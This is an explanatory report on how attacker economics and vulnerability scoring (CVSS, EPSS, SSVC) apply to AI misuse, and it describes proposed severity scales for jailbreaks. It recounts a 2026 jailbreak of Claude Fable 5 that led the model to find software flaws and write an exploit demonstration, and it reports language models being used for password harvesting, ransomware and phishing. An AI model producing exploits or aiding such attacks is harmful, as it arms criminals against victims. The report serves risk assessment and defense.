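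The other test concerns attacks that experts expected but that never came. Industrial controllers are small computers that operate machinery, pumps and building systems. About 100,000 of them were reachable over the internet, and researchers had warned for nearly a decade that criminals could take them over. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) tracked more than 10,000 controllers over four years. (A PLC is a common type of controller. Mirai is malicious software that took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and routers in 2016.) Over 60% of the controllers stayed at the same internet address for years, and fewer than a quarter ever received a software update, so on a weakest-link view they should have been easy to attack.

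Dodson and colleagues then looked for attackers in three places. A security company gave them a year of records from 120 decoy devices in 22 countries. Out of about 80,000 interactions, some 1,000 were attempts to change how equipment behaved. All but nine of these were versions of the Mirai malware trying to get into a decoy router. The other nine used an industrial protocol, the kind used to send commands to controllers. The researchers also searched 70 million posts on hacker forums and found fewer than 30 relevant discussions. Finally, they checked about 150,000 internet addresses a day that showed signs of Mirai and found no evidence that it had infected a controller.

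"When Will My PLC Support Mirai?" argues that attackers have shown little interest in internet-connected industrial controllers because attacking them would cost too much and earn too little. The largest group of connected controllers from one manufacturer had fewer than 10,000 devices, compared with 2.5 billion Android devices, so an attacker would have to build a new attack for each small group. The equipment needed to develop and test each attack could cost thousands of dollars. Most controllers have too little computing power to be worth hijacking and hold no data worth a ransom, and a factory could replace a locked controller as if it had broken.

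The evidence is better on mass attacks than on targeted ones. The forums were public, the researchers read only the English posts, and they could learn little from 120 decoys about an attacker who had already picked a particular power station. State-sponsored attackers did target industrial controllers, most famously with the Stuxnet malware, while ordinary criminals left them alone. Dodson and colleagues did not expect this to last, because manufacturers were moving to common software, which would merge many small groups of devices into a few big ones. They also warned that a tool built by skilled people can quickly change what unskilled people can do. For example, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 relied on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had allegedly developed and someone else had leaked.

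### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money. In his own version of the article, he accepts that defending against every attack is appropriate where security has to be very high. If an attacker puts an enormous value on success, *C*/(*G* + *C*) shrinks toward zero, so almost any attack becomes worth trying.

Suppose an attempt costs $10,000, has a 1% chance of success, and would earn a criminal $500,000 if it worked. The average income is $5,000 per attempt, half of what the attempt costs, so a sensible criminal never starts. A terrorist group that has $500,000 and wants only one success can pay for 50 attempts, which give it about a 40% chance of getting one. Because the expected loss hardly discourages such a group, a developer would be wrong to conclude from the absence of profitable attacks that nobody will try an unprofitable one.

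Mass attacks without a profit have happened. The cases that Dodson and colleagues studied include BrickerBot and NotPetya. BrickerBot's author, who was not doing it for money, claimed to have disabled more than ten million insecure devices so that Mirai could not use them, though that number may be inflated. NotPetya looked like ransomware but gave its victims no way to recover their files.

The number of successes an attacker needs matters, as does the motive. Thieves who must make a profit on average across thousands of victims face the combined resistance of all of them, whereas someone who needs a single success can pick the least protected target. Someone who wants an AI model's help with a weapon needs only the easiest route that gives enough help, so developers together form a weakest-link defense, in which one company's excellent safeguards can't make up for another's poor ones.

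Part of the theory still applies to terrorists and states, because they also have budgets. Herley considers an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand times. This attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success, whatever the motive. Someone planning a single large attack also doesn't get the practice that a scammer gets from thousands of failures. Costs can still stop these attackers, but a developer has to compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker can afford, not with what the attacker would earn.

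### How AI changes the cost per victim

Herley's reasons for ignoring non-scalable attacks depend on human labor being expensive. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models remove much of that expense. Criminals have had to choose between depth, which means a lot of work on one valuable target, and breadth, which means the same crude attack on millions. A model that can read a victim's files and adapt to them could give them both. The paper values an attack as

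value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit

Ransomware was profitable before AI models because nearly everyone wants their files back, so criminals didn't need to know anything about the victim. An AI model could raise the profit per victim by finding what each person would pay most to protect. It could also lower the cost of finding software flaws, making programs with few users worth attacking.

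The researchers tested the first possibility on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, with nearly a third of its results wrong. A language model found more than 600 with under 5% wrong, but cost $60 to $100. When the researchers gave a stronger model each employee's emails and asked about the people they wrote to, it correctly identified that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Doing this for the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. That is too much for a criminal who doesn't know which employees have a secret worth paying for.

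For the second possibility, Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 as vulnerable, and human checks confirmed 19, three of them with serious flaws. The model could not build working exploits, and they judged the attack too expensive to be practical, but they expected it to become affordable as prices fell. One small model was already more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and better at finding passwords. The model's mistakes wouldn't protect victims either, since a criminal whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only about 10% of the income.

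These results weaken several of the protections described above. Small, varied groups of targets were safe because each one needed its own attack, but a model can produce many different attacks cheaply. Work-averse attackers kept using their old exploits because new ones were expensive. Allodi and colleagues note that as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, their model reduces to the traditional one, in which an attacker may use any flaw at any time.

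Personalized phishing shows how large the change could be. Herley classed it as non-scalable because someone had to research each victim. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put the cost of generating one such email at $0.002 to $0.004. If a scam has a net gain of $1,980 per victim and each email costs $20 to prepare by hand, writing to everyone is profitable only if more than one person in 100 is viable. At $0.003 an email, that threshold falls to about one in 660,000. But generating the text is only part of the work. If collecting personal details, avoiding spam filters and answering replies still cost $1 per target, the threshold is about one in 2,000. That is a 20-fold improvement, compared with more than 6,000-fold based on the price of the email alone. Scammers would also still have to recruit money mules, which cheaper emails don't make easier.

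Other writers expect the same shift. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents will make it affordable to tailor an attack to each victim after breaking in. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) warns that small firms can no longer rely on being too unimportant to attack, because an automated campaign can include them at little extra cost. Both claims are forecasts more than measurements.

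Evidence on how much criminals have gained from AI so far is mixed. In a University of Edinburgh (2026) article about a peer-reviewed study of cybercriminals' use of AI, the university's Ben Collier said that criminals were experimenting with the tools but, as far as the researchers could tell, not getting real benefits from them. A few months later, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that a single hacker had used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, from writing the exploit code to negotiating with the victim. Anthropic found that the share of malicious hackers on its platform whom it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% within a year. Some criminals can succeed with AI while the average one gains little, and Anthropic's ratings don't measure income. But the Edinburgh findings describe an early stage of a fast-moving technology, so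 planning defenses around them would be risky.

Lack of expertise helped keep criminals away from industrial controllers, but it may also be a weaker barrier now. SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* describes an attacker with no experience of industrial systems who got the necessary knowledge from AI. The breach failed, so the case shows that AI can lead such a person to a target, but not that it can help them complete an attack.

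A lower cost per victim matters most to attackers who need many victims. A ransomware gang that can suddenly afford to attack thousands of small firms has a new business, and a jailbroken or downloaded model might be enough to run it. A group planning one mass killing would save little this way because it makes only one attempt. To help that group, AI would have to make the attempt more likely to succeed.

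## How software flaws are ranked, and where severity scores fail

Companies that run software had to rank possible attacks long before AI developers did. Art Manion, who led the analysis of software flaws at a Carnegie Mellon University security center, said in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* that 20,000 new flaws became public each year, and guessed that attackers used a few hundred at most. No company can fix every flaw at once, so most start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each one from 0 to 10. The 2026 severity scales for jailbreaks are partly based on CVSS, so its faults matter to AI developers too.

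### How CVSS builds a score

FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, has maintained CVSS since 2005. Under version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Seven of the answers have numerical values, and the eighth, scope, determines which version of the formula applies. The last column of the table shows the answers for Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs used for logging. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, allowed an outsider to run code on someone else's server.

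| Question | Possible answers and their values | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network 0.85, a nearby network 0.62, on the machine 0.55, physically present 0.2 | Network |
| Attack complexity: does the attack need special preparation or knowledge? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 | Low |
| Privileges required: what rights must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, a user's 0.62, an administrator's 0.27 | None |
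| User interaction: must a victim do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 | No |
| Scope: can the damage spread beyond the flawed component's own security boundary? | Unchanged, changed | Changed |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (three questions) | Total 0.56, some 0.22, none 0 | Total for all three |

The values for a user's and an administrator's rights rise to 0.68 and 0.5 if the scope changes. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the formula. The first four answers produce a subscore for exploitability:

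8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The three kinds of loss combine into a single number, *B*:

*B* = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

Because the scope changes, the impact subscore is

7.52 × (*B* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*B* − 0.02)<sup>15</sup> = 6.05

and the base score is

1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) = 10.73

CVSS caps this at 10.0. If the scope were unchanged, the impact would be 6.42 × *B* and the factor of 1.08 would not apply, so the score would be 9.8 after rounding up to the next tenth.

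CVSS multiplies the ratings for the obstacles an attacker faces, but then adds the result to the impact. Adding causes the same problem here as it did with the jailbreak that anyone could copy but that gained them nothing. A flaw that gives total control scores 6.0 even if the attacker needs physical access to the machine, an administrator's rights, special preparation and a victim's help. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read some private data at will scores 5.3. The formula sets the score to zero if a flaw does no damage, but it has no matching rule for a flaw that almost nobody could use. With the scope unchanged, going from the easiest attack to the hardest lowers the score by less than four points out of ten.

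Version 4.0 replaced this formula. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the maintainers removed scope and added a question about attack requirements, which are conditions that the target's setup must meet. As Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, analysts now rate damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems, and distinguish victims who must actively do something from those who play only a passive part. To produce scores, FIRST grouped all possible combinations of answers into 270 sets and had experts rank the sets by severity. These changes respond to complaints about scope and the formula, but a version 4.0 score still measures severity.

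### Severity used as risk

Severity is how bad an attack would be if someone carried it out, while risk also includes how likely that is. Many organizations treat a CVSS score as a measure of both. In a survey of 196 people who score flaws with CVSS, 56% used it to assess risk and 59% used it to decide what to fix first (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*). Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, observed that the US government and the payment card industry had both made ranking flaws by the base score alone an expected practice. Manion called it madness that companies argue over whether a flaw is "critical" or merely "high" because their legal duties depend on the label.

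FIRST replies that the base score was never meant to stand alone. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that publishers of base scores deliberately assume the worst about where the software runs. Users are supposed to adjust the score for current threats and their own systems, and the guide warns that skipping this step can lead to poor priorities. Manion agrees that the documentation is clear. He blames the way people use the scores, taking the free number from a public database without adjusting it. Only 55% of respondents in Wunder and colleagues' survey used the optional adjustments at work, though 70% wanted to.

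CVSS version 3.1 lets analysts adjust a flaw's severity score for the threat of exploitation, but the adjustment is small. Under FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, an analyst who finds no sign of a working exploit multiplies the score by 0.91. A flaw like Log4Shell with no exploit would therefore drop from 10 to 9.1 and still count as critical. Adjusting for local conditions can change the score much more, for example if a company keeps the flawed machine off the internet.

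The base score also gives equal weight to stolen data, altered data and a system that stops working. Manion objected that someone who runs safety-critical equipment would much rather lose secrets than have the equipment stop. The optional local adjustment lets users weight the three losses differently, so this objection applies mainly to people who use the base score alone. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) criticized CVSS in *Time to Change the CVSS?* for leaving out harm to human life, which matters a great deal for a flaw in a medical device.

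### Weights without a published reason

The CVSS specification doesn't explain why the formula raises a number to the fifteenth power, or why it gives total loss a value of 0.56. *Towards Improving CVSS*, a 2018 paper by Spring, Manion and others, argued that FIRST had not justified the formula with theory or evidence. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed its origin. Between 2014 and 2015, the maintainers sorted a set of real flaws into severity levels by judgment, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would reproduce those labels, but the equation couldn't reproduce all of them. FIRST never released the data, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

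Mell and colleagues therefore tested the formula against new judgments. They took the 66 combinations of answers that cover 90% of the flaws in the US database and asked 12 of the maintainers' experts to compare them in pairs. They used a voting procedure to merge the 12 rankings into one, then looked for the scores closest to the official ones that agreed with the merged ranking. The two sets of scores differed by only 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most.

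This is good evidence that the formula does what its maintainers wanted. It can't show that they were right about which flaws are worse, because the test compares their formula with their own opinions. A ranking of jailbreaks would have the same limitation if a company checked it only against the views of the staff who designed it.

A related objection is that CVSS does arithmetic on categories. "Some loss" and "total loss" are ordinal, meaning that one is worse than the other by an unspecified amount, yet the formula treats total loss as about two and a half times as bad. Manion compared this to adding "fastest" to "fastest", which has no meaningful answer. One defense of the weights is that the mathematicians chose them because they put flaws in roughly the right order. Mell and colleagues' result supports that defense, but it supports only the order. A flaw that scores 8 isn't twice as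 severe as one that scores 4, and a company that adds up the scores of all its unfixed flaws gets a total with no clear meaning.

Reporting scores to one decimal place can also mislead. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring and colleagues reasoned that if scores were accurate to within half a point, a flaw scoring 8.9 would have a 40% chance of really being critical. The half point comes from FIRST's specification. Mell and colleagues later pointed out that it measures how far the worst-fitting flaw in the original exercise fell outside its intended range, so it isn't a margin of error for every score.

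### Assessors who disagree

CVSS is supposed to give the same result whoever does the scoring. Wunder and colleagues tested this by having 196 participants each score four flaws of common types. One participant said that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses." For every flaw tested, about 60% chose "unchanged" for scope and 40% chose "changed."

Participants also disagreed about simpler questions. In one flaw, an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs when someone visits. The official answer counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants agreed. This choice can change the severity rating. If a flaw of this kind needs no account and causes some loss of confidentiality and integrity, it scores 6.1 (medium) with user interaction and 7.2 (high) without.

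Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their flaws again, along with two that were new to them. On the repeated flaws, 68% of these participants changed the severity level of at least one, and about 43% of the individual ratings changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference, but people who consulted the documentation while scoring did better. About 30% of the whole sample had never read it. Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had called troublesome, so the disagreement is probably worse than in everyday scoring. Even so, a person who can't reproduce their own rating after nine months isn't measuring a stable property of the flaw.

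Assessors may also be judging different things. *CVSS is dead to us* (daniel.haxx.se), by the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, describes a flaw that curl's security team rated low because an attack required unusual circumstances. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored it 9.1. The curl team had judged how likely the flaw was to cause trouble in practice, while CVSS scores are meant to reflect the worst case.

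Most users keep CVSS anyway, and about 80% of those in Wunder and colleagues' survey called it useful. One participant gave a possible reason: "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." Two analysts who disagree about a total score can at least use the questions to check whether they differ on the attacker's access or on the damage.

### Fixing flaws by score or by evidence of attacks

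In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) tested whether high severity scores predict attacks. They used a case-control study, a method that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. It compares cases, here flaws that attackers had used, with similar flaws picked at random. A warning sign, such as a high score, is worth acting on if it is much more common among the cases.

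*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), an earlier version of the study, describes the data. The US database held 49,599 flaws. Symantec had seen attackers use 1,277 of them, or 2.6%. The researchers also collected 8,122 flaws for which someone had published a demonstration exploit, and 114 whose exploits criminals sold in ready-made kits. The table shows how three simple rules would have performed, calculated from their counts.

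| Rule | Flaws to fix | Attacked flaws among them | Share of fixes that stop a known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything that scores 6 or more | 27,884 | 1,005 (79%) | 3.6% |
| Fix everything that scores 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 (48%) | 8.7% |
| Fix everything in a criminal kit | About 110 | About 80 (6%) | 76% |

In these raw counts, attackers had used 8.7% of flaws scoring 9 or more, compared with 2.6% of all flaws, so a high score does carry some information. The case-control comparison removed most of that advantage. Patching by CVSS score alone reduced risk by about 3%. Adding evidence of exploits raised the reduction to as much as 60%, and sale on the black market was by far the better evidence. The 2014 paper concluded that fixing a flaw because of its high score was no better than choosing at random. That conclusion may be a little harsh, because the researchers matched the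 flaws partly on characteristics that CVSS uses, such as the type of damage, and so may have removed some of the score's real value along with the distortions.

The criminal kits were accurate but covered few of the attacked flaws. A company that fixed only the flaws in the kits would have left about 94% of the attacked flaws open. It would have stopped a larger share of actual attacks than that figure suggests, because a small fraction of exploited flaws accounts for a very large share of attacks (Allodi, 2015).

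Symantec's data also left out attacks by skilled hackers on particular companies. Allodi and Massacci wrote for ordinary users whom nobody would single out. They noted that for a nuclear power plant, any demonstration exploit is a problem, because even a crash could become a national emergency. AI developers can't rely on records of past attacks to assess catastrophic misuse either, since most of it has never happened.

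Attackers still use only a small share of published flaws. In 2025 NIST put it at about 5%, roughly double the figure in Allodi and Massacci's data. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because security companies now watch more networks. Both also omit attacks that nobody noticed.

### Lists, predictions and decision trees

The simplest alternative to a severity score is a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA keeps such a list, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, and sets a deadline for federal agencies to fix each flaw on it. Log4Shell was added on December 10, 2021, and agencies had until December 24 to fix it, according to InventiveHQ's *CVE-2021-44228*. False alarms are rare because each entry requires reliable evidence of an attack. But the catalog covers well under 1% of published flaws, far less than the share that attackers use, and a flaw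 can be added only after someone has been attacked.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also hosts, is a machine-learning model meant to give earlier warning. Every day, it estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST compared it with CVSS on about 139,000 flaws in October 2023. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have meant fixing 57% of all the flaws, including 82% of those that attackers used that month. Fixing every flaw with an EPSS probability of at least 10% would have meant fixing only 2.7% of all the flaws, including 63% of those that attackers used. Attackers used about 65% of the flaws selected by the EPSS rule, compared with 4% of those selected by the CVSS rule.

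That spares a company with limited staff a great deal of work. It also leaves more than a third of the attacked flaws open, and a lower threshold would catch more of them but require more work. Spring and colleagues raised different objections. They said that nobody can plainly explain why such a model scores one flaw higher than another, and that it learned from private data. Those drawbacks matter less to someone who only needs to know what to fix first than to someone who has to defend the decision to a regulator.

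An EPSS score covers only the coming month. In 2025 NIST proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which combines a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that attackers have ever used it. Leaving out an adjustment for incomplete months, the calculation is

LEV = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

where each *p* is the EPSS probability for one 30-day period. A flaw with a 2% chance in each of 12 periods has a 22% chance of having been used at least once. This can help an agency estimate how many flaws are missing from a list such as CISA's. But LEV has no evidence of its own, so any systematic error in EPSS builds up over time, and when NIST published the metric it was still looking for partners to help measure its accuracy.

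Spring and colleagues preferred to do without scores. Their method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), is a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question until the user reaches an action. A company deciding whether to install a fix considers

- whether attackers are using the flaw, or a demonstration exploit exists
- how exposed the system is
- how useful the flaw is to an attacker, which depends on whether the attack can run automatically and how much each target is worth
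- how much harm an attack would do to people and to the organization's work

The decision tree has four possible outcomes: ignore the flaw for now, fix it at the next scheduled update, fix it sooner, or fix it immediately. Spring and colleagues applied the tree to a flaw in an insulin pump from a hospital's point of view. The flaw had a medium CVSS score of 5.3, but under the tree it had to be fixed ahead of the regular schedule because a wrong dose can kill within hours. Another flaw scored 8.8, but nobody had an exploit for it, and it could wait for the next scheduled update.

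SSVC treats severity and likelihood as separate questions, which answers the main complaint about CVSS. The evidence that people apply it consistently is weaker. In a pilot, six analysts agreed poorly on the question of how important the flawed product was to its maker. Spring and colleagues replaced that question and made about nine other changes, but didn't repeat the test. They had earlier dropped a question about what an attacker would gain strategically, partly to avoid speculating about motives. That makes sense for ordinary software flaws, but less so for catastrophic AI misuse, where the estimate of harm depends heavily on intent. SSVC's developers have also softened their position on CVSS. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* describes the two as complementary and suggests using the individual CVSS answers, though not necessarily the total, as inputs to a decision tree.

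### When AI writes the exploits

EPSS is trained on past attacks, most of which happened when a skilled person had to write each exploit. A flaw may have a low score partly because attackers didn't find it worth the work. AI agents can now do some of that work, as they did in the ransomware attack that Axios reported. That case weakens the assumption that writing an exploit takes scarce human labor, but one case isn't enough to measure how much more often attackers now use newly published flaws.

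The effect on the predictions depends on which flaws AI helps attackers exploit. If AI tripled the chance of attack for every flaw, one that EPSS rates at 1% a month would really have a 3% chance, and LEV would put its chance of attack over a year at 11% instead of the true 31%. The order of the flaws wouldn't change, so a company that can fix only 500 a month would still choose the right 500, but it would underestimate the risk from the rest.

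The ranking itself would fail if AI helped mostly with flaws that used to be hard to exploit. Some low-scoring flaws would then become more likely to be exploited than some high-scoring ones, and EPSS would underrate them until its developers had enough new attacks to retrain it. This seems the more likely of the two cases, at least partly because flaws that were already easy to exploit have less room to become easier. CISA's catalog makes no predictions, so it wouldn't have this problem, but a two-week deadline gives less protection if attackers can write an exploit within hours.

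Severity scores would go out of date too. In CVSS version 3.1, high attack complexity lowers the maximum score for a flaw with unchanged scope from 9.8 to 8.1, but AI may remove some of the difficulty that justifies the lower score. In SSVC, analysts judge whether an attacker can automate the first four steps of an attack, from studying the target to exploiting the flaw. As AI agents take over those steps, the answer will be "yes" for more flaws. Analysts can update an answer as soon as they learn of a new ability, without waiting for a record of attacks. But the question becomes less useful for ranking once most flaws get the same answer.

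Estimates of damage are more reliable than predictions of attack, because a flaw that gives an attacker total control of a server does so whether a person or an AI model wrote the exploit. A company that no longer trusts a low predicted chance of attack therefore has a reason to fix the flaws with the worst consequences first, even if nobody has exploited them yet.

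## Severity scales for jailbreaks

AI developers had no counterpart to CVSS in June 2026, when a leading AI model went offline for 19 days because of a disagreement over one jailbreak. Nobody denied that researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards, but the company and the government disagreed about how much that mattered and had no agreed way to settle it.

### The Fable 5 dispute

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government later learned of the researchers' report.

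On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter ordering Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model. The order applied to foreigners worldwide, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export-control law and reported doubts about whether the government can decide who may use an AI system.

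The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published its order, so its side of the story comes mostly from officials' remarks and press reports. Reuters obtained Lutnick's letter. Its main concern, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. According to the same account,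 relayed in *Suspending Fable 5 access*, the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that officials had heard of successful jailbreaks by several companies besides Amazon, and that Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) summarizes its statement that the jailbreak was narrow, that it turned up only minor, known flaws, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested this claim on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still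 trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic's evidence is far more specific than anything the government made public, but it covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. An official worried about foreign intelligence services would want to know what else the technique could unlock, and reproducing a handful of outputs on weaker models can't fully answer that. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that testers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so the department has staff who can check such a claim.

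Anthropic also classed the jailbreak as minor because it reached only the safety margin, meaning probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. That is debatable. Anthropic soon afterwards published a list of permitted and blocked uses in which finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other models can find it too, but developing an exploit counts as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models can write.

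### How Anthropic's draft scale works

The same post set out a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which Anthropic was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (no concern) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

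| Axis | What the assessor judges | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences | Output that scanners, public exploit kits or weaker models already provide |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | Many different ones | A single flaw (scores 0) |
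| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | A technique that is already public | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret (scores 0) |

IT Brief New Zealand describes a middle step for discoverability, a technique that standard professional testing would turn up.

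The axes separate the two kinds of skill that attackers need. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, and ease of weaponization concerns skill with AI models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only three are real, picking out those three takes the expertise that the jailbreak was meant to supply.

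The assessor adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, however, the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in its own right, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer cannot fix the jailbreak quickly; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

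Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, the Java flaw that scores 10 on CVSS. In two of its three imagined cases, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. In the third, a jailbroken model finds it today, when every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing each time, but in the third case the attacker gains nothing, so the level drops to CJS-0.

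As a hypothetical example, suppose the 2021 jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it finds only one flaw, and 3 each for ease and discoverability, for a total of 10. Today its capability gain is 0, but plain addition would still give it 6, ranking a useless jailbreak above some harmful ones. The zero rule reduces its total to 0. By contrast, Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10 because it measures what the flaw can do to an unpatched server.

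The fall to zero does not break the rule against lowering a level, because that rule only stops assessors from arguing for a lower level than their own addition gives. Someone who reassesses the jailbreak years later starts from the tools available then.

### Three other proposals

CNAS designed its axes for government officials who have to decide how to respond to a jailbreak:

- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
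- Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks means how dangerous the resulting content is, from things already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

CNAS's universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth has no equivalent in Anthropic's draft, though it can matter a lot. A single forbidden answer about hacking is much less useful to a criminal than an agent that will work through a whole break-in. Deeper jailbreaks also take more work. CNAS notes that Britain's AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend the jailbreak to agents.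 CNAS doesn't put numbers on its axes or add them up. It recommends that officials match the response to the assessment, from asking for a patch to requiring identity checks or cutting off public access. Officials could also help likely victims strengthen their defenses.

The *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is a formula from 0DIN, which pays researchers for finding jailbreaks. It gives a score from 0 to 10:

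JEF = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*)

*V* is the share of AI companies whose models the jailbreak works on, and *M* is the share of individual models. *R* is the share of test subjects it works for, which 0DIN calls retargetability, and *F* is the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five companies' models, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with output of 80% quality. The calculation is

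10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95

JEF is the easiest of these scales to reproduce because most of its inputs are counts. But it doesn't compare a jailbreak's output with what is already available, so a jailbreak that yields only what a library book contains can still score 10. It also weights all subjects equally, so getting a model to recite a copyrighted children's novel, one of 0DIN's standard tests, adds as much to *R* as getting its help with a biological weapon.

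In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026). Those criteria correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. All of the Forum's members already treated advanced cyberattacks as a key risk in their safety frameworks, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Such frameworks set out when a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards, and a jailbreak scale is used to judge how badly those safeguards have failed.

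### A mixture of severity and risk

Despite its name, the CJS scale measures more than severity. Capability gain and breadth concern what an attacker gets, while ease and discoverability concern how likely attackers are to use the jailbreak. Anthropic describes real-world risk as a major consideration in the grading. However, the scale covers only part of the formula for expected harm. Its axes cover the capability gain *g* and the share *s* of attackers able to use the route, but not the number of people with intent, *N*. The damage per success, *D*, enters mainly through capability gain, where the top score requires severe consequences.

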